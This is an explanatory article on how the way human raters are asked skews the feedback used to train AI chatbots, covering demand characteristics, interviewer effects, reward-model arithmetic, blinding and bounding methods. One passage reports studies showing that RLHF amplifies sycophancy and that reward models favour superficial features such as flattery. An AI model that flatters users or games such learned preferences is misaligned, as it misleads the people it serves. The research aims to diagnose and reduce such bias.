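# Measurement reactivity in human feedback on AI systems: what survey methodology and psychology offer

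## How feedback on AI is collected and why the asking can change the answer

Feedback on AI is any human judgement of an AI system's output that is used to train or evaluate the system. The people who give it, called raters, include paid annotators, study participants and many ordinary chatbot users. Developers train chatbots to produce answers that raters prefer, so anything that influences the ratings also affects how the chatbots answer.

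Survey methodologists and psychologists have studied for decades how people answer questions, and have often found that asking changes the answer. People may reply differently because someone is watching, because of who is asking, or because they know what the reply is for. The general term for this is measurement reactivity. When it affects raters, a developer trains the system on answers that may differ from what the raters think.

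### The forms that feedback takes

Paired comparison is the most common form of feedback. A rater reads a prompt and two outputs and marks which output is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B. The AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work, which has no midpoint, so raters could not mark a tie. Developers usually reduce the answer to A or B before training, so most of this detail never reaches the model. ChatGPT puts the same question to ordinary users when it shows them two answers and asks them to choose one. Lambert reproduces one such pair, in which the answers are very similar, to show how noisy these data can be.

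On a rating scale, people score one output at a time, for instance from 1 to 5. Developers can turn scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring output with a lower-scoring one. Thumbs up or thumbs down is the crudest scale, and some training methods can use it directly. In an interview, a researcher or a chatbot asks open questions about the system, and people answer in their own words. Interviews suit evaluation better than training, although Lambert mentions methods that train on written feedback.

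Developers can infer preferences from how people use a product, without asking them anything. The image generator Midjourney makes several pictures for each prompt, and the company trains on which one the user selects. *Preference Data on a Budget* (tianpan.co, 2026), a practitioner's blog post, argues that users already produce the most valuable preference signal when they use a company's product, but that product teams fail to log it.

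Outsiders can rarely check how a company puts its questions to raters. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them.

### From one choice to a trained model

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot for comments on a cover letter. Output A lists three faults. Output B opens with a sentence of praise and then lists the same three faults. A rater picks B.

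In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that choice helps to train a reward model, which is a separate model that predicts which outputs people prefer. The reward model gives every output a single score. To get from scores to choices, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces its role in RLHF to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. The formula gives the probability that a rater prefers B to A:

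$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,B)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Here x is the prompt, r(x,A) and r(x,B) are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give B a probability of 0.5, and a one-point lead for B raises it to about 0.73. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

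Suppose the reward model starts with a score of 0.2 for A and 0 for B, so it predicts a 45% chance that a rater will choose B. The rater chose B, so training raises B's score and lowers A's. The lower the predicted probability of the actual choice, the bigger the adjustment. Over many raters and many similar pairs, these adjustments balance when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who chose B. If that share is p, the gap between the scores (B's minus A's) settles at ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero for an even split. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate that a shift from 50% to 53% produces a gap of about 0.12.

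Last, the developer trains the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour. If this optimisation worked perfectly, a reward gap of Δr would multiply the odds of producing B rather than A by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, the gap of 0.12 created by an extra three raters in a hundred would multiply the odds that the chatbot opens with praise by 3.3. Real training doesn't optimise perfectly, and the size of the effect depends heavily on λ, but a small lean in the raters' choices can become a large one in the chatbot's outputs.

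The reward model receives the rater's choice of B but not her reason for it. She may find that praise makes criticism easier to take in, or she may prefer A but think the company wants a friendly assistant. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* makes the more general point that the single score reflects the annotator's psychology, the interface and the framing of the comparison, as well as helpfulness and honesty.

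### Reactivity and the errors that resemble it

Measurement reactivity occurs when measuring something, or people's awareness of the measurement, changes the thing being measured. In the cover-letter case, one could test for it by showing the same two outputs to the same kind of rater and varying only how the raters are asked, for example by changing the company name or the stated purpose of the task. If the share who choose B differs by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to how the raters were asked.

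In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that developers who train on such choices assume that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Reactivity violates the second assumption. It differs from a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no opinion for the asking to distort.

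It also differs from random error. A distracted rater sometimes clicks the wrong button, but she is as likely to err towards A as towards B, so the errors cancel out over many ratings.

Unrepresentative raters are another separate problem. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) gives the example of a keen cyclist who resents cars parked in bike lanes. Such a person may be more likely to take a job labelling photographs of bike-lane violations, and also more likely to see violations where others see none. The cyclist's labels are sincere, but they skew the data if too many cyclists sign up. The developer can address this by recruiting other people or giving the cyclists' labels less weight. Neither step helps against reactivity, because if everyone in the population shades their answers the same way when a technology company asks, even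 a representative sample will do the same.

### Where a rater can edit an answer

Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps: comprehension, retrieval, judgement, and mapping to an option. The rater of the cover-letter comments first has to work out what the question means, since "better" could mean more useful to the applicant or more pleasant to read. She then retrieves relevant information, such as her experience of job applications and whatever she remembers of the instructions. She forms a judgement from this and maps it onto one of the options on the screen. She can also return to an earlier step, for instance when seeing a "tie" button makes her wonder how large a difference has to be to count.

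Eckman and colleagues point out that respondents may deliberately change a true answer at the mapping step to avoid revealing something sensitive. For example, a rater may privately settle on A but click B.

People can also change their answers to save effort. Survey respondents who notice that every "yes" brings follow-up questions learn to say "no". Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, saw a related pattern in labelling when he asked annotators to check values that an AI had supposedly extracted from documents. Annotators were less likely to correct a value when flagging an error meant they had to supply the right one.

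The asking can also change the answer before the mapping step. Suppose the company's name leads the rater to read "better" as "friendlier". She compares both outputs on that basis and honestly concludes that B wins, so she has no private preference for A to edit before she answers. Letting people answer in secret can bring out a judgement they are hiding, but it can do little about one that a cue has already formed.

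### How far labelling resembles a survey

Most of what we know about reactivity comes from surveys and psychology experiments, so its value for AI depends on how similar those tasks are to AI feedback tasks. On the surface they are very similar. *Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023) observes that surveys and annotation tasks both present a stimulus and a fixed set of options. Labels also respond to layout, as survey answers do. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) reports an experiment with five designs of one labelling task. Across the designs, the share of items that annotators marked as offensive language ranged from 52% to 59%, and the share marked as hate speech ranged from 27% to 34%.

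Eckman, Plank and Kreuter are careful about the differences, though, and each of them bears on reactivity.

Survey respondents answer a fixed set of different questions, while labellers judge similar items over and over, often until they choose to stop. A rater who does four hundred comparisons for the same client, perhaps with comments on her work in between, has much more time to guess what the researchers hope to hear than a respondent who sees each question once.

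Survey respondents mostly answer questions about themselves, whereas labellers mostly judge other things. Labellers should therefore have less motive to edit their answers, since calling one paragraph clearer than another reveals little about them. But RLHF raters are often asked for personal opinions, and answers to opinion questions are especially easily influenced by context. Such answers can also reveal something about the rater, as when she judges whether a joke about immigrants is harmful.

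Surveys and data labelling differ most in their purpose. A survey estimates a figure for a population, such as the proportion of adults without health insurance, and a bias makes that figure wrong. Developers use labelled data to teach a model a pattern that it can apply to unlabelled cases. In RLHF, a bias that raises every output's score by the same amount does no harm, because only the differences between scores matter. But a bias that favours one feature, such as opening with praise, becomes part of the pattern, and the reward model will apply it to prompts that no rater has judged. Testing the reward model on comparisons that the developer set aside will not expose the problem if the same raters made them under the same conditions, because learning the bias helps the model predict those raters' choices.

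### Why more raters do not remove a shared bias

A recorded rating has four parts:

$$y_i = t + b + c_i + e_i$$

The rating from rater i is y_i. The true judgement, t, is what raters would answer on average if being asked gave them no cues and had no consequences for them. The bias shared by all raters is b, and the bias particular to rater i is c_i, which here includes honest differences of taste. The rest, e_i, is noise that varies from moment to moment.

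Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide a label in a similar way, but the part their annotators share is the difficulty of the item, not a reaction to being asked. They fitted their model to 500 items on which four annotators had each decided whether one sentence follows from another. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). When they counted a label as an error only if the annotator later rejected it, the order reversed, with 1.19 between annotators and 0.05 between items. The size of each part therefore depends on what counts as the true label. If the consensus does, a bias that all four annotators share cannot appear as error, because it is already part of the consensus. Checks that reward raters for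 agreeing with each other also miss such a bias.

The cover-letter case shows what this does to training. Suppose raters score the pair from −3 (A far better) to +3 (B far better), and that the two outputs are in truth equally good, so t = 0. All raters suspect that the company wants a friendly assistant, and this pushes every score 0.3 points towards B. The rater-specific biases average zero with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the noise averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.6. Together they give a single score a standard deviation of √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. Provided the raters are independent, averaging n of them divides that spread by √n:

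| Number of raters | Shared bias in the average | Standard error from the other two terms | Where the average falls about 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 to 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.28 to 0.32 |

The two outputs are equally good, and with 25 raters a careful analyst might still conclude that. With 10,000 raters, the analyst would be almost certain that B is better, because the larger sample removes the sampling uncertainty that was the only reason for doubt.

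The reward model is skewed in the same direction. If the scores follow a bell curve and each rater picks the output her score favours, 61.8% will pick B. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that into a reward gap of 0.48, although the true gap is zero. More data only make the estimate of 0.48 more precise.

This can happen even if the bias affects only some raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a case in which a fifth of the annotations come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose one kind of response. The overall share then shifts by three points, however many raters there are. Their numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured such a shift in RLHF data, but the arithmetic applies to any reaction that pushes raters in a common direction. If half the raters lean towards what they think the company wants and the other half lean equally hard against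 it, the two reactions belong in c_i and average out.

Later stages of training can amplify biases in raters' feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses raters' bias for or against answers that agree with the user, and shows that, under idealised conditions, the direction of this bias determines which way the trained model shifts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares people with preference models, which serve as reward models, on pairs that isolate superficial features of the text. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, which the paper links to imbalances in the training data. People favoured these features less than the models did, so a slight bias in the feedback seems to have grown during training.

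Reactivity in feedback has four main sources, and each could bias many raters' answers in the same direction. Demand characteristics are cues in a study or task from which participants can infer what the researcher expects or hopes to find. An interviewer effect is the part of an answer that depends on who or what asks the question. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good by prevailing norms. Finally, raters who know their answers will train an AI may choose the behaviour they want it to learn, even where that differs from their opinion of the output.

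## Demand characteristics: raters who respond to what the developer seems to want

Study participants usually want the study to succeed and look for signs of what would count as success. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, called these signs demand characteristics and argued that every experiment has them.

Orne came to the idea through research on hypnosis. He wanted to know whether a hypnotist has unusual control over people, so his team looked for a task that people who were not hypnotised would refuse. One task was to add up neighbouring digits, 224 sums to a sheet, from a stack of about 2,000 sheets. The experimenter took away each participant's watch, promised to return eventually, and gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, participants worked for several hours under written instructions to tear each finished sheet into at least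 32 pieces and start on the next. They explained afterwards that it must have been an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials in groups of three or four, but the team never found a task that participants would refuse.

Orne attributed this to a wish to be a "good subject". Students tend to think that research matters and want their part in it to be useful, which is why so many ask at the end whether they ruined the experiment. They work out what the experimenter hopes to show, then behave in a way that supports it. The clues include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the scores should change. After long interviews with participants, Orne concluded that most of this behaviour happens without conscious intent, and he did not regard it as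 faking.

Orne also showed that cues can produce results by themselves. Other researchers had reported that people who spend hours cut off from sights and sounds develop odd mental symptoms. Orne's team left participants for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, but added cues from those studies, including release forms and a red panic button. Ten control subjects spent four hours in the same room without the button and knew they were controls. On 13 of 14 measures, the two groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted from the cues alone.

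A cue can change a rating only if the rater notices it, wants to act on it and can. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, discuss how each of these conditions can fail. The rater of the cover-letter comments may miss the hint that the company wants a friendly assistant, or may not care what the company wants. But she could easily act on the hint, because she can see which output opens with praise.

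Orne suspected that cues influence participants most when they convey an experiment's purpose without making it obvious. A participant who is fully aware of what the experimenter hopes for may lean the other way to be honest.

### Identical videos in Bangalore

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect in a setting close to a product test in *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (2012; HCI is human-computer interaction). In 2011 they held 450 short interviews in Bangalore, India, with 250 auto-rickshaw drivers and 200 students at an elite scientific institute. All the participants were men and both interviewers were women. The interviewer showed each man two identical smartphones, told him that the same video would play on both, and pointed out the one that used "my new player". She played a 21-second music clip on each phone, in random order, and asked which looked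 better or whether they looked the same.

In the first experiment, the clips were identical. Of 200 participants, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other phone and 56 saw no difference. Those who stated a preference favored the interviewer's phone by about 2.5 to 1, where honest guessing would give about 1 to 1.

The ratio varied with both the interviewer and the respondents. Rickshaw drivers favoured a foreign interviewer's phone by 35 to 7 (5 to 1) and a local interviewer's by 19 to 9 (2.1 to 1). Students favoured the foreign interviewer's by 25 to 11 and the local interviewer's by 24 to 14. With so few people, the difference between the drivers' two ratios could be chance (p = 0.13).

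In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one clip obviously worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 pixels to 120 × 90 and halving its frame rate. In some interviews nobody claimed either player as their own, and in the others the interviewer claimed the one showing the worse clip. Each row of the table covers 50 people.

| Participants | Who claimed the degraded clip | Preferred the degraded clip | Preferred the good clip | Saw no difference |
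|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

All three increases over the "nobody" rows are too large to be due to chance. The paper also reports that drivers preferred the inferior video when the foreign interviewer claimed it as hers, but this is less certain, because a group with no preference could easily split 27 to 19 (p = 0.24). Still, a researcher with only those 50 answers could not have told which player was better, whereas drivers chose the better one by 38 to 4 in the interviews without a claim. Drivers favoured the foreign interviewer's clip more than the local interviewer's, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.049). However, the foreign interviewer needed a translator, so the drivers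 answered her in front of two people.

Participants defended their choices in detail. One student praised the frame rate of the interviewer's player, though both players had the same frame rate. Dell and colleagues take such comments as evidence that many people really believed they saw a difference. If so, letting them answer in secret would not have changed their answers much.

A participant who hears "my new player" may favour the player because it belongs to the woman in front of him or because he expects new things to be better, and the Bangalore experiments cannot separate these two reasons.

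### New versions and supposed AI

In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) tested the effect of calling a product new without claiming it as their own. They gave 48 people four pairs of products to try: two mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically. They differed only in details such as colour or font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers rotated the labels, designs and order so that none could systematically favour one version.

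The share of participants who preferred the version labeled "new" varied by product type. The highest share was 77%, which is not necessarily the share for chatbots.

The label slightly affected performance with the mouse and keyboard. People missed the target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2% fewer typing errors with the "new" keyboard. Politeness towards the researcher is unlikely to explain these improvements, although participants who want the new device to succeed may try harder with it. People rated the "new" search engine up to 7.1% higher.

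By contrast, participants rated whichever chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other one. This figure does not measure the effect of the label, because it compares the preferred chatbot with the other one rather than the "new" chatbot with the "old" one. People tend to score their favourite higher whatever their reason for preferring it, and two conversations with the same chatbot can differ in quality. The result does suggest that people can clearly rank one chatbot above another when the two work identically.

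The word "AI" can raise expectations in a similar way. Ma and colleagues describe a study in which Kosch and colleagues told participants that an adaptive AI was supporting them, although the system gave no support. This changed participants' expectations and their ratings of the system. Denisova and Cairns likewise found that a simple instruction led players to believe that a game had improved adaptive AI when it did not. In these placebo effects, participants judge through their expectations and, unlike Orne's good subject, need not be trying to please anyone. A developer who looks only at the ratings cannot tell a placebo effect from an attempt to please.

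The reward model usually doesn't receive the label that the rater saw, so it ties the preference to something in the text. If raters prefer the version labeled "new" and that version happens to use more bullet points, the reward model will learn to reward bullet points.

### Experiments that found little or nothing

Large online experiments have mostly found weak demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people, told some of them the hypothesis in advance, and compared the size of each experimental effect between those who were told and those who were not. In one experiment, participants chose between two news items from different outlets, to test whether they favoured an outlet friendly to their own party.

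Telling participants the hypothesis made no reliable difference to their answers, although they did notice the information. Without it, 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list afterwards, and explicit statements raised that share by 14 to 19 percentage points in the first survey. Mummolo and Peterson also offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. The bonus did affect workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In an experiment on whether Americans are less willing to attack a democracy, it increased the effect by 14 points. Even the bonus did not change the answers of people from a commercial survey panel, who seemed to pay less attention.

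de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, pushed harder. Across 11 standard economic tasks and about 19,000 participants, they told some people "you will do us a favor" by choosing a higher or lower amount than usual. The gap between the two groups ranged from about 0.25 to 1 standard deviation, depending on the task. When the researchers only stated what they expected participants to do, the gap fell to between 0.1 and 0.3. In the journal version of the paper, de Quidt (2018) and his co-authors report bounds that average 0.13 standard deviations and conclude that typical demand effects are probably modest.

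In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) repeated one of these tasks, in which a person divides a dollar with a stranger. They used the milder wording with workers on the platform Prolific who had completed more than 500 tasks. Of those told that the researchers expected generosity, 57% thought the hypothesis was that people would give a large share, compared with 14% of those told nothing about it. Yet the first group gave 35 cents on average and the second 32, a difference that could be chance. Many of these workers noticed the cue and could easily have acted on it, so motivation is the condition most likely to have been missing.

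Coles and colleagues pooled 252 results from 52 studies in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*. On average, telling people the hypothesis moved their answers towards it by 0.21 standard deviations. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. Most of the studies took place in person with students, and Woodley and colleagues note that effects were smaller in the online ones.

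### What could reconcile the findings

Having a person present may be part of the explanation. In Bangalore, participants gave their answers in person to the woman whose work they were judging, whereas participants in the online studies had no one in the room to please.

Online participants may also fail to help researchers because they cannot work out how. In many survey experiments, each person sees only one version of a question and has to guess what the other version contains to know which answer would help. A rater who compares two labelled outputs does not have this difficulty. But the difficulty cannot be the full explanation, because participants in the news experiment could have helped with a single click and did not.

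The closeness of the options probably matters more. People who choose a news outlet, or decide how much of their own money to give away, have reasons that can outweigh a hint. People comparing two identical videos have no such reasons. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for this in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*. They imagined a dishonest researcher who asks one group for higher answers and the comparison group for lower ones. Where a real difference existed, for instance in how people value long-shot and near-certain lotteries, even these opposite requests did not erase it. Where earlier research predicted no difference, the requests could create one in the larger online samples.

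Developers often generate both outputs in an RLHF comparison from the same model or from neighbouring versions, so many comparisons are close, like Lambert's ChatGPT pair. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about demand effects than average survey researchers do.

An effect that psychologists call small can also matter more in training than in a survey. The average effect in the meta-analysis was 0.21 standard deviations. By the same arithmetic as in the cover-letter case, a push of that size would lead 58% of raters to choose the output the developer seems to want over an equally good one, and would create a reward gap of about 0.34. No one has shown that this average carries over to RLHF, but the effect would have to be well below it before a developer could ignore it in close comparisons.

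### What a paid rater can infer about the client

Paid raters receive far more information about what the developer wants than survey participants receive about what the researcher wants, and much of it is legitimate. If the guidelines tell raters to mark down flattery, a rater who does so is doing her job. The problem arises when raters infer preferences that the developer never meant to express.

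Raters can easily infer what the developer wants from worked examples. If the better answer in every sample pair happens to be the longer one, they may conclude that the developer likes length. Quality checks can signal the developer's preferences more strongly. In a common check, the developer slips in comparisons for which it has already chosen the right answer, and raters who disagree too often may lose work. This catches carelessness when an answer contains a clear factual error, but on matters of taste it rewards raters for predicting the developer's opinion.

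Pay gives raters a reason to act on what they infer about the developer's wishes. Mummolo and Peterson point out that Mechanical Turk workers attend closely to what a researcher expects, because the researcher can reject their work and a low approval rate shuts them out of future tasks. Even so, the workers in their study acted on a stated hypothesis only when a bonus depended on doing so. A rating job that pays for agreement with the company's answers more closely resembles the bonus condition. The reassuring results from online experiments therefore apply best to raters whose pay does not depend on which output they choose.

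Deference is hard to distinguish from saving effort, because both motives can lead an annotator to accept an AI-supplied value. The annotators in Beck's experiment corrected fewer of these values when a correction meant extra work, but they may also have assumed that the client trusted the values.

A developer can ask raters what they think the client wants, but Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance". Participants know that admitting to too much insight could spoil their data, and researchers don't want to lose it, so neither side pursues the question. He recommended starting with an open question about the purpose of the study, not accepting "I don't know", and saving specific questions for later. Someone who has not seen the participant's answers should ask the questions.

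### Hiding the cue

Blinding means hiding from raters anything that would reveal which output the developer favours. To compare an old chatbot with a new one, the developer removes model names, version labels and release dates from the screen, and randomises which output appears on the left. An outside firm recruits the raters so that they do not learn who is paying. The staff who brief the raters should not know which model produced which output, because they could reveal this in conversation.

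In the Bangalore interviews where nobody claimed either player as their own, participants were in effect blinded, and both drivers and students picked the better clip. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* also uses blinding, for one of its outcomes. The chatbots' messages in that study resembled some of the questions that participants answered afterwards, so participants could simply have echoed them. The researchers therefore had raters score the quality of participants' strategies without knowing which kind of chatbot each participant had used.

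Blinding fails if raters can tell which chatbot wrote an output. Orne described the same problem in drug trials, where patients realise they are on a placebo because they lack the side effects that others on the ward have. Raters who use chatbots every day may recognise one by a phrase it often uses, its formatting or the way it declines requests.

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking raters which of two outputs came from the new model. If all the raters were guessing, about half would be right. Suppose 70% are right. If a share k of the raters recognise the model and the rest guess, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.7, so k = 0.4 and the blinding has failed for 40% of raters.

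That calculation can mislead, though. Raters who assume that new models are better will attribute whichever output they preferred to the new model, and if it is better, they will often be right without having recognised its output. Orne raised this objection to his own interviews, since people may infer the hypothesis from how they behaved. To address it, he questioned a separate group who had seen the procedure but not taken part. A developer could likewise show the outputs to people who never rate them and ask which model wrote which. Some may still guess from quality, so it helps to include pairs in which the older model's answer is clearly better.

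Rewriting all outputs in one neutral style would make them harder to recognize, but raters would then be judging text that no user will see. If the developer also wants to improve tone and formatting, the rewriting would remove differences the raters are supposed to judge.

### Pushing raters in both directions

When blinding is impossible or unconvincing, a developer can estimate how much demand could distort raters' answers. De Quidt and colleagues deliberately create demand, once in each direction, and measure how far the answers move. This gives a range that should contain the answer people would have given without any demand.

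Suppose a developer compares a new chatbot with the previous one, and raters can see which is which. The developer randomly assigns raters to three groups, and each rater makes one comparison. The first group reads neutral instructions. The second reads the same instructions plus a sentence saying that the developer expects people who see them to choose the new chatbot less often than they normally would. The third reads what the second group reads, but with "more often" in place of "less often". The figures below are invented.

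| Instructions | Share choosing the new chatbot | 95% interval with 1,000 raters per group | 95% interval with 2,500 raters per group | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Less often" | 53% | 49.9% to 56.1% | 51.0% to 55.0% | 0.12 |
| Neutral | 58% | 54.9% to 61.1% | 56.1% to 59.9% | 0.32 |
| "More often" | 62% | 59.0% to 65.0% | 60.1% to 63.9% | 0.49 |

Write a for the share who would choose the new chatbot if demand played no part, and a⁻ and a⁺ for the shares under the downward and upward pushes. The method then gives:

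$$a^- \le a \le a^+, \quad \text{here } 53\% \le a \le 62\%$$

The neutral result of 58% may therefore be up to five points too high or four points too low. Even the lower end, 53%, is above 50%, so if the method's assumptions hold, demand alone doesn't explain the new chatbot's lead. If the downward push had produced 47%, the developer could not have said which chatbot raters prefer.

Sampling error weakens the conclusion. With 1,000 raters per group, the lower end of the range could be as low as 49.9%, so a cautious developer would not yet declare a winner, though with 2,500 it is safely above half. The same issue arises with real data. In one effort task in the paper's *Online Appendix*, the bounds are 175 and 953, but the 95% confidence interval around them runs from 73 to 1,058.

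Even if the new chatbot wins, the size of its lead is uncertain. Training depends on the implied reward gap, which is four times as large at the top of the range as at the bottom. The method bounds an average, so it cannot correct individual ratings. Ratings from the two pushed groups are useful for the audit but should not go into the training data.

One of the range's two assumptions is that the pushes don't backfire on average. The developer can check this, and 53%, 58% and 62% are in the right order. When de Quidt and colleagues observed the same people with and without a push, only about 5% moved against the push.

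The other assumption, which no one can check directly, is that the pushes are at least as strong as any demand already present. If raters believe that their contract depends on favouring the new chatbot, one sentence about the developer's expectations will hardly change their ratings, and the true share could be below 53%. Asking for a favour is a stronger push, which makes the assumption more plausible but also widens the range. A push may also fail to undo a placebo effect. A rater who honestly sees the new chatbot as better because of its label may still see it that way whatever the developer expects.

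Comparing two candidate models is harder. Suppose a second new chatbot, tested against the same old one, wins 55% of comparisons with neutral wording, and 51% and 60% with the two pushes. Let a₁ be the first candidate's demand-free share and a₂ the second's. The bounds on the difference combine the low end for one with the high end for the other:

$$a_1^- - a_2^+ \le a_1 - a_2 \le a_1^+ - a_2^-, \quad \text{so} \quad -7 \le a_1 - a_2 \le 11 \ \text{points}$$

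The first candidate's three-point lead under neutral wording could therefore reflect anything from a real lead of 11 points to a real deficit of seven. This range includes cases where demand helps one candidate and hurts the other, which is unlikely if raters see both under the same label. The pushes moved each candidate's result by nine points. If this means the hidden demand was also equally strong for both, and if it favoured both, it cancels out and the real lead is three points.

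de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the evidence from economics and conclude that good design is normally enough, with bounds for the cases where doubts remain. The same order suits feedback on AI. Blinding costs little and removes a cue from every rating, while the bounds in this example require three times as many raters and only reveal how large the problem could be.

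## Interviewer effects: who or what asks for the rating

The rickshaw drivers in Bangalore favoured a foreign interviewer's video player more strongly than a local interviewer's, so their answers depended partly on who asked. Such an interviewer effect can arise because respondents react to something they see or hear in the interviewer, such as race, sex or accent. It can also arise because some interviewers read questions faster, press harder for detail or interpret vague replies more generously than others. The answers one interviewer collects therefore tend to resemble each other, even if all the interviewers on a survey look and sound alike.

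### Traits that respondents can see or hear

The polling company Gallup pooled surveys from 2001 to 2004 to test whether an interviewer's race affected Americans' answers to a question about the future of relations between black and white people. Both black and white respondents were more hopeful when they thought the interviewer was of the other race. Gallup found little or no such effect on the large majority of its questions, so an interviewer's race seems to matter most when the question is about race.

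Respondents react to the race they think their interviewer is, and on the telephone they often get it wrong. When Pew Research Center (2017) asked people to guess their interviewer's race, about a fifth of those with white interviewers guessed incorrectly. Sorting answers by the interviewer's actual race will therefore make the effect of perceived race look smaller than it is.

Paid raters may never meet an interviewer, though they may join a video call with the team leader who explains the task. Users interviewed about a product see or hear whoever asks the questions. A chatbot that asks for feedback also has traits, such as a name, a tone and sometimes a voice.

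### The personal stamp

Survey researchers measure the personal stamp of interviewers with the intraclass correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is the share of the total variance in the answers that comes from differences between interviewers:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance measures how much interviewers differ in the average answer they obtain, and the second measures how much the answers to a single interviewer vary around that interviewer's average. If it makes no difference who asks, ρ is zero.

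Beullens and Loosveldt (2016), in *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey*, calculated ρ for 48 questions from a large face-to-face survey held every two years. In most earlier research, ρ had ranged from 0 to about 0.05. Finland's average was 0.02 in all six rounds they examined, but Ukraine's ranged from 0.21 to 0.26. This means that more than a fifth of the variation in Ukrainian answers was associated with who conducted the interview.

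Even a small ρ matters, because each interviewer collects many answers. A habit that pushes one answer up tends to push the others up too, so the errors cancel out more slowly than independent errors would. The design effect is the factor by which this inflates the variance of an average:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of answers per interviewer. *The anchoring method*, an article on estimating interviewer effects, gives 35 answers per interviewer and a ρ of 0.03 as typical values. The design effect is then 1 + 34 × 0.03, or about 2, so a survey of 2,000 people is only as precise as 1,000 independent answers. Users of survey data seldom allow for this. Beullens and Loosveldt searched 221 articles based on the European Social Survey and found none that discussed interviewer effects.

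Interviewers can also distort the relationships between answers. Beullens and Loosveldt imagine two interviewers who ask people about their calorie intake and their weight for height. If one tends to get high figures for both and the other low figures, the two quantities will look more closely related than they are. When the analysis of the real data compared only people who had the same interviewer, the average relationship between pairs of answers shrank by about a fifth or more in Kosovo, Romania, Turkey and Ukraine.

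This second problem is more worrying for RLHF, because a reward model learns relationships between features of a text and raters' judgements. Suppose generous raters happen to score most of the long outputs and strict raters most of the short ones. The reward model would then learn to reward length, even if no rater cares about it.

### From interviewers to raters

Raters who each give many labels produce the same kind of clustering. Suppose a developer collects 50 labels from each of 60 raters, 3,000 in total, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 3,000 labels carry about as much information as 508 independent ones.

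The table shows what happens with other ways of dividing the work, if ρ stays at 0.1.

| Raters | Labels per rater | Total labels | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 3,000 | 5.9 | 508 |
| 60 | 500 | 30,000 | 50.9 | 589 |
| 600 | 5 | 3,000 | 1.4 | 2,143 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 1.0 | 3,000 |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same 60 people adds almost no information. If labels from the same rater have an intraclass correlation of 0.1, these raters can never provide more information than 60 / 0.1 = 600 independent labels, however many they produce. Hiring more raters helps far more, although each new rater needs training.

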